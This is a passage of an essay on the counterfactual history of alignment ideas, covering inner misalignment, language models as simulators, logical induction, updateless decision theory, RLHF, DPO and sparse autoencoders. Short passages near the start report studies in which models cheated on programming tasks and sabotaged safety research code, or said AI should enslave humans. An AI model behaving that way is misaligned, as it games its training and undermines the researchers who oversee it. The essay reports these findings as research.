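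The most interesting rival to the 2016 version of the idea comes from ordinary machine learning. In November 2020, Alexander D'Amour and a large group of colleagues, mostly at Google, described "underspecification". They found that models with equally good test scores can behave very differently in real use, because the training data do not determine which of many solutions training will find. Underspecification doesn't involve goals or deception, so it is at most a loose match for inner misalignment. But the researchers were trying to make medical and language models reliable, and they had little need of alignment theory to notice the problem. Someone worried about the goals of advanced AI could have got from there to inner misalignment fairly quickly. Without the early writing by Yudkowsky, Christiano and their colleagues, the central idea might have arrived 2 to 6 years later.

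A 2025 experiment at Anthropic came closer to the original worry than the video game did. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where cheating could earn a high score. Once it learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in situations unrelated to the training tasks. For example, it tried to sabotage the code of a safety research project in 12% of trials. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared.

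The reward was partly at fault, since training rewarded the model for cheating. But the model was never rewarded for sabotaging research, so the result is relevant to inner misalignment. It still doesn't demonstrate a mesa-optimizer as described in the 2019 paper, because the experiment did not show that the model was pursuing one stable goal.

### Language models as simulators

Inner misalignment, as Hubinger and his co-authors described it, assumes that a trained model may have a goal of its own. In September 2022 a pseudonymous researcher called janus argued in the essay *Simulators* that this assumption is misleading for language models trained only to predict text. Such a model can continue a speech by a saint or a murderer equally well. Janus compared the model to the laws of physics, and the characters it produces to things that happen under those laws. A character may have goals,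 but that doesn't mean the model shares them. A researcher who accepts this will spend more time studying which characters a given prompt or training method brings out than what goals the model has.

Three months later Jacob Andreas of MIT published *Language Models as Agent Models*. He argued that text comes from people with particular beliefs and aims, so a model that predicts text well tends to infer those of the likely writer. If a passage contains a confused student's errors, the model should predict more errors. Andreas presented the paper at a conference in December 2022. Submissions were due that summer, before *Simulators* appeared, so he probably reached the idea independently.

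The match is loose. Both writers held that one model can represent many agents and that the context determines which appears. Andreas was interested mainly in how well language models understand communication, and did not claim that alignment researchers had been using the wrong picture of AI. In 2023 Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds made a case closer to janus's in *Role play with large language models* (*Nature*). But they cite *Simulators* and use its terms, so their paper is evidence of its influence.

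The idea also had precursors among people who used GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020. In early 2021 Reynolds and McDonell advised users to get better answers by invoking a character who would know the answer. Thousands of people could see that the model took on whatever role a prompt suggested, and millions could once ChatGPT appeared at the end of November 2022. Without janus, someone else would probably have published the central idea within a few months, and almost certainly within a year. The argument about what it means for alignment would have taken longer, perhaps 1 to 3 years, because it required someone who knew the older theories about goal-directed agents and had spent a lot of time with language models.

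This is the shortest of the four delays, perhaps because many people could already use language models. In 2001, by contrast, nobody could experiment with an agent that sought resources in pursuit of arbitrary goals.

Recent experiments suggest that the simulator view still partly applies to language models, though some researchers doubt this because companies now train the models heavily to act as one helpful assistant. In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave malicious answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, and in some of them it said that AI should enslave humans. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI later found that a pattern of internal activity associated with villainous characters in text strongly influenced this behaviour. On the simulator view, the training had made a bad character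 more likely to appear. A single deeply hidden goal fits the results less well, because training on a few hundred examples of good behaviour largely reversed the change.

In January 2026 Christina Lu and colleagues compared the internal activity of three open-weight models as they played 275 characters. The main difference between characters was how closely each resembled the models' usual assistant. When the researchers pushed a model's activity away from the assistant, it took on other identities more readily. So training seems to give a model a default character but leave others available. These results don't rule out goals that belong to the model as a whole. janus's main claim was about how to think of such systems, and the experiments make it more useful but don't settle it.

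The table gives the histories in the format used for Goodhart's law, with a column for the estimated delay. The intervals are calculated from publication dates, and the delay ranges are the judgements explained above.

| Idea | First statement | Nearest strict match | Nearest loose match | Doubts about independence | Interval | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental convergence | Yudkowsky, 2001 | Omohundro, 2007, nearly strict | Ryan's novel, 1977, and a remark credited to Minsky, both earlier | Serious: Omohundro had contact with the same circle | Nearly strict: 6.5 years. Loose: none, since the matches came first | 2 to 8 years |
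| The shutdown problem, as a question of design | Soares and co-authors, 2014 | None known | Hadfield-Menell and co-authors, 2016 | Serious: the later paper cites the earlier one | Loose: 2 years. Strict: open | 1 to 5 years |
| Inner misalignment, central idea | Arbital, by 2016 | Hubinger and co-authors, 2019 | D'Amour and colleagues, 2020 | Serious for the strict match, few for the loose one | Strict: 3 years. Loose: 4 years | 2 to 6 years |
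| Inner misalignment, full account | Hubinger and co-authors, 2019 | None known | Christiano, 2019, slightly earlier | Serious: same research community | Loose: none, since the match came first. Strict: open | 1 to 3 years |
| Language models as simulators, central idea | janus, 2022 | None known | Andreas, 2022 | Few: he probably submitted his paper before the essay appeared | Loose: 3 months. Strict: open | Under 1 year |
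| Language models as simulators, argument about alignment | janus, 2022 | Shanahan and co-authors, 2023, nearly strict | Andreas, 2022 | Serious for Shanahan and co-authors, who cite janus | Nearly strict: under 1 year. Loose: 3 months | 1 to 3 years |

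## Delays for formal theory

The sample contains two pieces of formal theory, logical induction and updateless decision theory. Logical induction has no known rival after ten years. Updateless decision theory had a close match in an academic philosophy draft that may be slightly older than the theory.

### Prices for mathematical statements

Probability theory doesn't allow for uncertainty about mathematics. One of its laws is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Because this is a mathematical truth, "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, so a reasoner who obeys the law must be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, which is impossible for someone who hasn't calculated it.

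In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) proposed a standard that a limited reasoner can meet. They treat probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. Each day, a slow process of deduction produces more theorems, while computer programs called traders buy and sell shares based on the prices. Prices meet the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader can exploit them. A trader is efficiently computable if the time needed to compute its strategy for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

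A trader exploits the market if the possible values of its holdings never fall below some fixed loss but have no upper limit. These values cover every way the statements could still turn out, given the theorems proved so far. For example, suppose "1 + 1 = 2" always costs 50 cents and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 100, the trader has risked at most $50, and it gains another 50 cents every day from then on.

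A trader can also profit without knowing which statements are true. Suppose there is a proof that at least one of two statements is true, and their shares cost 20 and 30 cents. Together, one share of each costs 50 cents and is worth at least $1, even if nobody ever finds out which statement is true.

The criterion also implies that the prices converge to consistent probabilities. If there is no quick way to predict the digits of π, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents as n grows. Garrabrant and colleagues list 17 properties that earlier writers had wanted from reasoning about mathematics. They designed their algorithm to have only two of them, that a computer can run it and that no efficient trader can exploit it, and proved that ten more follow.

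### How the construction meets the criterion

The algorithm first needs a way to set prices against a single trader. The trader must say in advance how much of each statement it would buy or sell at every possible set of prices, and these amounts must change continuously as the prices change. The algorithm then looks for prices that stay the same under this rule:

new price = old price + amount the trader would buy, cut off at 0 and 1

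Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees that such prices exist. At these prices the trader buys only what costs $1 and sells only what costs nothing, so it can't make a profit however the statements turn out. A computer can find these prices only approximately, but it can keep the trader's gain on day n below 2⁻ⁿ dollars, so the total gain stays below $1 however long the market runs.

There are infinitely many efficient traders, so the algorithm combines them into one fund. It lists them and gives each one every possible budget of b dollars, scaling down any trade that could lose more than the budget. The kth trader with budget b gets a weight of 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ in the fund. The traders' combined weighted losses can't exceed $2, so if any trader could gain without limit, the fund would too. But the algorithm sets its prices against the fund, which can't gain more than $1, so no efficient trader can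 exploit the market.

Continuity also handles paradoxical statements, such as one that is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. If traders could buy at any price below 50 cents and sell at any other, no price would be stable. A stable price can exist if traders' behaviour changes continuously with the price, and over a series of such statements it approaches 50 cents.

Nobody would use the algorithm in practice, because it is extremely slow and no program can compute in general how long the price of a provable statement will take to get close to $1.

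### Precursors of logical induction

Good, the statistician who wrote about switching machines off, recognised the problem in 1950. Garrabrant and colleagues name many other precursors. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti had justified ordinary probability theory by showing that anyone who breaks its laws will accept a "Dutch book", a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Ian Hacking in 1967 and Ellery Eells in 1990 called for weaker versions of this test that a limited reasoner could pass. In 1964, Haim Gaifman worked out what it means for probabilities over logical sentences to be consistent, and Solomonoff published a theory of prediction that combines all computable hypotheses.

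Several more pieces appeared shortly before the result. In 2012 Abram Demski described a computable method whose probabilities become consistent in the limit, and Alina Beygelzimer, John Langford and David Pennock studied a market of bettors that learns to predict events. In 2013 Scott Aaronson argued that any solution would need the theory of computational complexity. That year Marcus Hutter and colleagues also proposed attractive probabilities for logical sentences, but Will Sawin and Demski showed that no algorithm can approximate them.

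The paper's references omit a close precursor, *Defensive forecasting* (2005), which comes from a programme by Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk that rebuilds probability theory on betting games. In its simplest game, a bettor reveals a continuous rule for how much to bet at each forecast, and a forecaster then gives the probability of an event. The forecaster can always prevent the bettor from gaining. If the bettor would buy at some forecasts and sell at others, the forecaster can choose a forecast in between at which the bettor does nothing. If the bettor would always buy, the forecaster can say 100%, and if the bettor would always sell, 0%.

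This is the one-event version of the pricing step in logical induction. *Predictions as statements and decisions* credits Akimichi Takemura with a more general version from 2004 and relates it to an earlier lemma of Levin's. Garrabrant and colleagues may have rediscovered the step independently, although the lack of a citation doesn't prove this. The match is loose because the forecasting game does not involve theorems, statements that may never be settled, or a fund that combines all efficiently computable traders.

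### Whether anybody else was close

In April 2024 John Wentworth asked readers of LessWrong, a forum where much alignment theory first appears, for discoveries that nobody else was close to making. One commenter in the thread, *Examples of Highly Counterfactual Discoveries*, nominated logical induction. The commenter reviewed earlier work, including Shafer and Vovk's, and concluded that "nobody else was close before Garrabrant".

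That is one person's informed opinion, given in a thread that had asked for such examples. Another commenter pointed out that such claims are hard to verify even when every expert in a small field agrees, because the experts may be modest or their students may have been a year away from the same result.

The first commenter had also expected the result to be impossible, and wrote that anyone with some experience in logic would expect a self-reference paradox to rule it out. This suggests that the idea was surprising, but also that some capable people never tried.

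Few people were looking for logical induction, which is an obvious objection to calling it a rare insight. The paper's acknowledgements name 13 people, several of whom worked at MIRI or were close to it, and Garrabrant had co-written three other papers on related problems that year. The people most likely to have found it otherwise were probably in his own group.

On the other hand, the problem had been in print for 66 years, and very able people had written about it. But most of the philosophers were describing a fault in the theory of rational belief, and few were trying to build an algorithm. Neglect therefore seems a good explanation for the long wait before about 2012. It is a worse explanation for the delay after that, when Hutter's group and Demski were working on the problem but made only partial progress. Sawin and Demski had also proved that several natural requirements conflict,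 so anyone trying to solve the problem had to know which ones to give up.

The dates of the precursors do little to settle how long the delay was. Most of the mathematical tools existed by about 1970, which would make it 46 years. The delay would be only three years if Aaronson's argument about complexity was the last precursor needed.

The ten years since publication add little evidence about how long rediscovery would have taken. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) presented a short version of the result, so many of the people best placed to rediscover it had a chance to read it. If a quarter of the capable people never heard of it, the ten years count as only 2.5 years of opportunity for independent rediscovery. Even at a rediscovery rate of 0.3 a year, which means an average delay of about three years, there would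 be a 47% chance of seeing no rediscovery in that time.

A rival might also have used a different definition. A commenter in the thread described unpublished work on a weaker criterion, under which traders must actually make money instead of holding ever larger bets that pay only in ever less likely worlds. The two criteria are provably equivalent for computable prices. A strict match should therefore include this version, which makes rediscovery a little easier than the exact wording of the 2016 paper suggests.

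Without the five authors, the full result would probably have arrived 5 to 20 years later. The lower end assumes that Demski, Christiano or another researcher near MIRI would have kept working on the problem. The upper end would be higher if AI systems had not begun to do research mathematics, though someone would still have had to ask them for such a criterion. If Garrabrant alone had been absent, the delay might have been much shorter, because his four co-authors would still have been there.

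### Choosing a policy before the evidence arrives

Updateless decision theory addresses what an agent should do when something else can predict its choices. It recommends the policy the agent would have judged best before seeing any evidence.

The standard example is counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov introduced on 19 March 2009, according to *Timeline of decision theory*. Omega, a reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands tails, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid had the coin landed heads. The coin has landed heads, and Omega asks for the $100.

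Paying now costs $100 and brings nothing in return. But before the toss, a policy of paying was worth 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950 on average, while refusing was worth nothing. Causal decision theory judges an act by its effects, and evidential decision theory judges it by what it indicates about the world. As *Updateless Decision Theory* notes, agents following either theory refuse to pay when Omega asks, although they would have seen the value of agreeing beforehand. An updateless agent pays. Omega doesn't need to be very reliable, since paying is the better policy if it raises the chance that Omega predicts payment by more than one percentage point.

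Wei Dai described the theory on LessWrong that August in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009). The agent is a program that considers what would happen, in every world it cares about, if it gave a certain output for a certain input. In counterfactual mugging, the program's answer to "heads" affects both what happens after heads and Omega's prediction after tails. The agent takes both effects into account because it never discards the tails world.

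Dai's first version chose the output for each input separately, which causes trouble when copies of an agent have to coordinate. Suppose two copies receive the numbers 1 and 2 and win only if they choose different letters. Neither copy has a reason to prefer A or B. In February 2010 Dai changed the theory so that the agent chooses all its answers together, such as "A if I am 1, B if I am 2". McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the value of such a policy f as:

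EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) U(E)

The sum is over possible histories E. M(f, E) is the probability of E if the agent follows policy f, and U(E) is how much the agent values E. The agent finds the policy with the highest sum and then does what that policy prescribes for the input it receives.

### Who else proposed it

The closest match comes from the philosopher Christopher Meacham, whose draft of *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2009) is dated 20 May 2009, twelve weeks before Dai's post. The paper appeared in a journal in 2010. He was responding to a debate about agents who would do better if they could bind themselves to a plan.

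In one example, Satan offers Eve infinitely many pieces of an apple, one after another, and she will be expelled from Eden if she takes infinitely many. Each extra piece makes her slightly better off whatever else she takes, so standard decision theory tells her to take them all. Meacham proposed that agents should instead do what they would have wanted to bind themselves to do. His "committal decision theory" gives each strategy CS the value:

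CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(w : CS) · iu(w)

Here ic is the agent's initial degree of belief in each possible world w, given the strategy, and iu is how much the agent initially values that world. The formula has the same form as McAllister's. Meacham's strategies also cover every decision problem at once, so his draft is closer to Dai's corrected theory of 2010 than to the original post.

Unlike Dai, Meacham left open whether to use a causal or an evidential version, and only the evidential version reliably agrees with Dai when a prediction was made before the agent could influence it. Meacham also did not describe agents as programs or discuss what follows logically from a program's output. His draft is therefore a nearly strict match for the rule of choosing by policy, but not for Dai's whole theory.

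Meacham and Dai appear to have worked independently. Meacham cites neither LessWrong nor anyone associated with it, and Dai presented his theory as a synthesis of ideas from the forum and a few of his own. The date on Meacham's draft doesn't show when other people could first read it, but Dai would have had little reason to look for it.

Meacham did know the older work on commitment. In 1990 Edward McClennen argued that a rational agent can resolve on a plan and keep to it, and in 1994 David Gauthier defended keeping some assurances even when breaking them would benefit the agent. Both ideas only loosely match Meacham's rule. He points out that his rule, unlike theirs, doesn't require an agent to have made an earlier commitment. In counterfactual mugging, an updateless agent pays even if it had never thought about Omega before the coin landed.

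Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real* (2006) is another loose match. It discusses a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. A predictor puts $1 million in the first box if she expects you to take only that box, and always puts $1,000 in the second. Causal and evidential decision theorists take both boxes whatever they see, so they usually find only the $1,000. Drescher argued for taking only the first box, even though the choice can't change what is already in it. His argument resembles updateless decision theory but doesn't include its general rule. Drescher knew of Dai's theory by the time he commented on cousin_it (2010), *Another attempt to explain UDT*, but that was four years after his book. How much the book influenced Dai is unclear.

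In 2012 the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn argued that causal decision theorists should take only one box in the ordinary version of Newcomb's problem if their causal model includes their own decision. He was extending his own earlier work and probably didn't need Dai's. This is the loosest of the matches, because Spohn addressed how to model a decision and did not say that agents should ignore evidence when they choose a policy.

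On LessWrong, Yudkowsky also had a related theory, timeless decision theory, which other users were discussing although he had not published it. Dai said he wrote his post partly because he saw no sign that Yudkowsky would publish soon. Yudkowsky outlined his theory six days later. Its agents still updated on evidence before they chose, so it too only loosely matches Dai's.

Without Dai, Meacham's paper would still have put the rule of choosing by policy in print within about a year. The version for programs would probably have taken 1 to 3 years, since Nesov had already posed the problem it solves, which several people on the forum were debating. Alignment researchers could have taken longer to adopt the idea if they had needed to find it in a philosophy journal.

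### Why the two histories differ

Philosophers had been arguing about Newcomb's problem since 1969, so many people could have noticed that an agent might do better by choosing a policy. Far fewer were trying to build an algorithm for mathematical uncertainty. We would expect this difference in delay between the two results if delays depend on how many people are looking, but also if logical induction was simply harder.

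The results also differ in size. The core of updateless decision theory fits in one line, while the paper on logical induction has over 120 pages and combines a definition, an algorithm and dozens of theorems, so a strict match for the whole paper was less likely. Its pricing step, which is closer in size to Meacham's formula, did have an earlier match.

Interest in updateless decision theory also encouraged work on logical induction. Dai assumed that an agent has a "mathematical intuition" for guessing what follows from its choices, and called the handling of such uncertainty an open problem. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Updateless decision theory*, much of the research on his theory then focused on that problem. Some people were therefore looking for something like logical induction because of updateless decision theory, and without it logical induction might have taken even longer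 to find. Logical induction only partly solved the problem, because Garrabrant and colleagues could not guarantee sensible answers about what would follow if an agent did something that it provably will not do.

As in the previous table, the delay ranges are judgements.

| Idea | First statement | Nearest strict match | Nearest loose match | Doubts about independence | Interval | Estimated delay |
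|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical induction | Garrabrant and colleagues, 2016 | None known | Takemura, 2004, and *Defensive forecasting*, 2005, for the pricing step only | Some: the 2016 paper does not cite them, but its authors may have known of similar results | Loose: none, since the matches came first. Strict: open | 5 to 20 years |
| Updateless decision theory, choosing by policy | Dai, August 2009 | Meacham, draft dated May 2009, nearly strict | McClennen, 1990, and Gauthier, 1994, both earlier | Few for Meacham, though the date his draft became public is uncertain | Nearly strict: 3 months, with Meacham first. Loose: none, since the matches came first | Under 1 year |
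| Updateless decision theory, as a theory of programs | Dai, August 2009 | None known | Yudkowsky, August 2009; Drescher, 2006, earlier | Serious for Yudkowsky, who wrote on the same forum | Loose: 6 days. Strict: open | 1 to 3 years |

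## Delays for training and interpretability methods

For each of the four empirical techniques in the sample, two groups at some point published closely related work within a month of each other. That suggests short delays, but the groups had usually read the same earlier papers, and a near tie late in a method's history is poor evidence of how much later someone else would have produced its first version. As before, the delay ranges are judgements.

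### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Someone has to define the reward, which is hard for a task such as cleaning a table. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) replaces the hand-written reward with a model that predicts people's judgements. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides RLHF into three steps. People evaluate some of the system's outputs, a reward model learns to imitate their evaluations, and the system is then trained to produce outputs the reward model scores highly.

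Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used this method to train agents that played Atari games and controlled simulated robots. A person watched two clips of an agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one. The reward model gave each moment of a clip a reward and used the totals to predict the person's choice:

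P(A preferred to B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

Here R_A and R_B are the total predicted rewards for the two clips. If they are 2 and 1, the model predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. Training adjusts the rewards so that the predictions fit people's choices. Meanwhile the agent learns to get more predicted reward, and people compare clips of its new behaviour.

People judged less than 1% of what the agents did, which made the method practical. About an hour of a person's time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a behaviour that is hard to write a reward for by hand.

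Christiano and colleagues did not present the basic approach as new. Riad Akrour and colleagues had used it in 2012 and 2014 on much simpler tasks, with rewards built from hand-chosen features, and had asked people to compare whole runs. By switching to short clips, Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons for less than ten times as much human time. Aaron Wilson and colleagues had already compared clips in 2012, but with simulated judges. In 2008, Bradley Knox and Peter Stone had introduced TAMER, which learned to predict a trainer's ratings of an agent as the agent acted. The main advance in 2017 was to make learned rewards work with deep neural networks on much harder tasks.

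Three months after that advance, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) published a rival method in *Deep TAMER*. A trainer watched an agent play the Atari game Bowling and rated its actions as they happened. A deep network learned to predict the ratings, and the agent always took the action with the highest predicted rating. After 15 minutes of feedback, agents often outscored the people who had trained them.

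This is a loose match, because the agent considers only the next rating and does not use reinforcement learning to plan for later ones. Warnell and colleagues also cite the June paper, which appeared three months earlier, long enough for them to have reacted to it. They probably would have done the project without it, though, because it continued a line of work that Stone, one of the coauthors, had begun nine years earlier.

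The first strict match came almost a year later, in machine translation. For *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (May 2018), Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler asked students to rate 800 translations, trained a reward model on the ratings and used it to improve a translation system. The system gained more than one point on BLEU, a standard measure of how closely a translation resembles a human one. An earlier trial with 148,000 star ratings from users of a shopping site had failed, apparently because the ratings were unreliable, so much of the paper is about how consistently people rate translations.

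Kreutzer and colleagues cite both TAMER and the 2017 Atari paper, which weakens the case for independence. But translation researchers were already training systems on simulated ratings, as in *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback* (2017), which appeared only a month after the Atari paper. Replacing the simulated ratings with real ones was a natural next step in their own work.

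Without "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017), someone would probably have combined rewards learned from human feedback with deep reinforcement learning within 6 months to 2 years. The estimate extends to 2 years because Christiano recalls that, before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought training on expensive human evaluations was impractical. If that view had persisted, few people would have tried it.

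### From summaries to chatbots

In September 2019 two groups published work on summarising news articles with a reward learned from people's judgements. ROUGE, the usual automatic score, hardly distinguished good summaries of an article from mediocre ones, so Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, trained a reward model on 2,500 existing human ratings. Readers rated summaries from a summariser trained with this reward model above those from a version trained on ROUGE.

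About two weeks later, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied RLHF to GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had already trained on a large amount of web text. People chose the best of four passages, and a reward model r learned from their choices. The language model then trained on a modified reward:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))

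Here x is the prompt, y the model's text, π the model in training and ρ the original model. The second term penalizes drift from the original model, which keeps the text coherent and stops the model in training from finding strange passages that the reward model scores highly. With 5,000 human choices, the model learned to continue stories in a requested style, and people preferred its text to the original model's 86% of the time. Summarization went less well. After 60,000 choices, the model mostly copied whole sentences from the article, perhaps because the human judges used copying as a quick sign of accuracy.

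Ziegler and colleagues describe the work by Böhm and colleagues as concurrent. The two papers were almost certainly independent of each other, but not fully independent of the 2017 work. Böhm and colleagues don't cite that work, but they cite the translation researchers who built on it.

Text systems trained on a learned human reward would have arrived no later without the OpenAI team. The team's contribution was to train a large, general language model this way. Since GPT-2 and similar models were public by the end of 2019, someone else would probably have done that within 6 months to 2 years.

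The use of RLHF in general-purpose chatbots is harder to judge, and Christiano and Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued about it in early 2023. OpenAI had used RLHF in InstructGPT, an instruction-following model announced in January 2022, and then in ChatGPT that November. Christiano said RLHF "was definitely going to be done sooner or later". OpenAI had started before the method mattered commercially, and he thought others would have used it once it did. He expected that John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have tried RLHF or something equally good. He thought that in the most likely world without RLHF, cruder methods worked just as well.

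Habryka replied that, well after GPT-3 came out, Anthropic was the only other capabilities-focused lab that had set up its own RLHF system. He discounted Anthropic because many of its staff came from OpenAI, and he did not count Schulman as independent because Schulman also cared about safety. Teams with no link to Christiano would have been better evidence.

The record contradicts part of this. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook, lists two DeepMind systems from 2022, GopherCite and Sparrow, among the early uses of RLHF on language models. But these are weak evidence for Christiano's view, because three DeepMind researchers had co-written the 2017 paper, and Geoffrey Irving, who started OpenAI's work on RLHF for language models, had since moved to DeepMind. The German groups that worked on translation and summaries are better evidence, since they had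 no apparent tie to OpenAI and weren't working on AI safety. They had the method but weren't building general chatbots.

Habryka's evidence is also more about uptake than discovery. OpenAI had published its method by 2019, so any large laboratory could have copied it before 2022, but hardly any did. Companies that were slow to use a published method might have been even slower if they had needed to invent it. His point is compatible with Christiano's, because a development that is certain to happen can still be delayed by three years. Without the OpenAI group and its former members, chatbots trained with RLHF would probably have arrived 1 to 3 years later. The estimate is not higher mainly because companies had a strong commercial motive to make language models behave well once the models were good enough to sell.

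The two also disagreed about how much such a delay would have mattered. Habryka pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved erratically and sometimes threatened users in February 2023. A commenter had guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF, and Habryka took this as a sign that the alternatives were inadequate. Someone else replied that older models without RLHF did not repeat themselves the way Bing did, so Microsoft had probably trained it badly.

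Christiano guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI brought powerful AI forward by perhaps "a few days". If companies had relied on other methods in the meantime, RLHF itself could have come two years later and still delayed powerful AI by only days. He also thought the best argument against the early work having much impact was that most follow-up methods worked poorly on models the size of GPT-3. Those methods had to wait for larger models anyway, so a delay to RLHF might have delayed them by less.

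RLHF is still widely used, but it no longer dominates the later stages of training. In the November 2026 edition of his book, Lambert describes it as one stage among several. Companies use a growing share of their computing power for reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code.

### Direct preference optimisation

RLHF is awkward to run because it involves training several models in sequence and then using reinforcement learning, which can be unstable. In May 2023, Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that a language model can learn from people's choices without a separate reward model or any reinforcement learning.

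They started from the same goal as RLHF, which is to earn a high reward while staying close to the original model. For any reward r, there is a formula for the model that achieves this best:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here π_ref is the model before this training, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from it. Z(x) makes the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1. Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, because it is a sum over every answer the model could give. But the formula can also be solved for the reward:

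r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The predicted choice between two answers depends only on the difference between their rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same Z(x), and it cancels. This leaves a loss that is easy to compute for each pair of answers:

loss = −log σ( β log(π(y_c|x) / π_ref(y_c|x)) − β log(π(y_r|x) / π_ref(y_r|x)) )

In this formula, y_c is the answer people chose, y_r is the one they rejected, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). At the start of training, π and π_ref are the same, so the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If β is 0.1 and the model's probability of giving the chosen answer doubles while that of the rejected answer halves, the value inside σ becomes about 0.14 and the loss falls to 0.63. Training continues in this direction over many pairs.

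The closest rival came out first. Twelve days earlier, Yao Zhao and colleagues at Google had posted *SLiC-HF* (2023), which also trains a language model on pairs of answers without reinforcement learning. Its loss has two parts:

loss = max(0, δ − log π(y_c|x) + log π(y_r|x)) − λ log π(y_ref|x)

The first part penalises the model unless the chosen answer is more likely than the rejected one by a margin δ. The second rewards the model for keeping a good reference answer y_ref likely, and λ sets the weight of this reward. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) notes that people can also use the method with a separate ranking model, which makes it closer to ordinary RLHF.

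The two methods are loosely similar. Both make chosen answers more likely than rejected ones, but *SLiC-HF* doesn't compare the model being trained with the original model, and it isn't derived from RLHF's goal. They were almost certainly developed independently, because twelve days is too short to produce either paper and *SLiC-HF* built on the same Google team's work from 2022. In April 2023, Zheng Yuan and colleagues at Alibaba had posted another related method, RRHF, which trains a model to rank several answers correctly.

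Outside language models, the idea of skipping the reward model was about ten years old. Another survey, *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), names two groups that in 2012 and 2013 learned an agent's behaviour directly from preferences. One was Wilson's, whose use of clips Christiano's team had adopted.

Without the Stanford group, the central idea would have arrived no later than it did, but the exact loss might have come a few months to a year later. The formula for the best model was already in print, and Tomasz Korbak and colleagues had used it in 2022 to explain what the penalty in RLHF does. The remaining step was to solve the formula for the reward and notice that Z(x) cancels. That step is short and clever, and after ChatGPT many people were looking for a cheaper way to do RLHF.

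The later history shows how little publication order can matter. According to Lambert, the Google method did not catch on, for several reasons that are hard to separate, while the Stanford method became popular only after about five months in which nobody released an influential model trained with it. *Direct Preference Optimization* reports good results "with virtually no tuning", but people training chatbots first had to discover that the method needed surprisingly low learning rates (smaller adjustments at each step). Zephyr-Beta, the model that made the method popular, came out in October 2023.

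By 2024 Meta and NVIDIA were using direct preference optimisation or variants of it on some of their main models. It remains popular in 2026 with people with little computing power, although Lambert finds that methods based on reinforcement learning still prevail among developers with the resources to use them. In August 2026 *SP3O* (2026) returned the idea to Christiano's original setting, learning from comparisons of short segments of behaviour without a reward model.

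### Sparse autoencoders

The two remaining techniques work on a model's internal activity. Many neurons in a neural network respond to several unrelated things, which makes it harder for researchers to understand what the network is doing. In September 2022, Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic proposed an explanation for why they do in *Toy Models of Superposition*.

A layer with 512 neurons could represent 512 features of a text, such as "this is in French", with one neuron for each. It can represent more by giving each feature a direction, meaning a particular pattern of activity across many neurons. This is called superposition. More than 512 directions can't all be at right angles to one another, so the features interfere slightly, but the interference is usually small enough to tolerate if only a few features are present in any one text. In one of the very small networks that Elhage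 and colleagues trained, five features shared two dimensions, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the separate features. It takes the layer's activity x, a list of numbers, converts it into a much longer list f, and then rebuilds x from f:

f = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Df + c

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training sets the values of W, b, D and c. The first term of the loss is large when the rebuilt activity x̂ differs from the original. The second is large when many features are active at once, so it pushes most of them to zero. Researchers also limit the size of the columns of D, because otherwise training could lower the second term by making every feature tiny instead of setting most of them to zero. Each column of D is the direction of one feature, and researchers work out what a feature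 stands for by reading the texts that activate it most.

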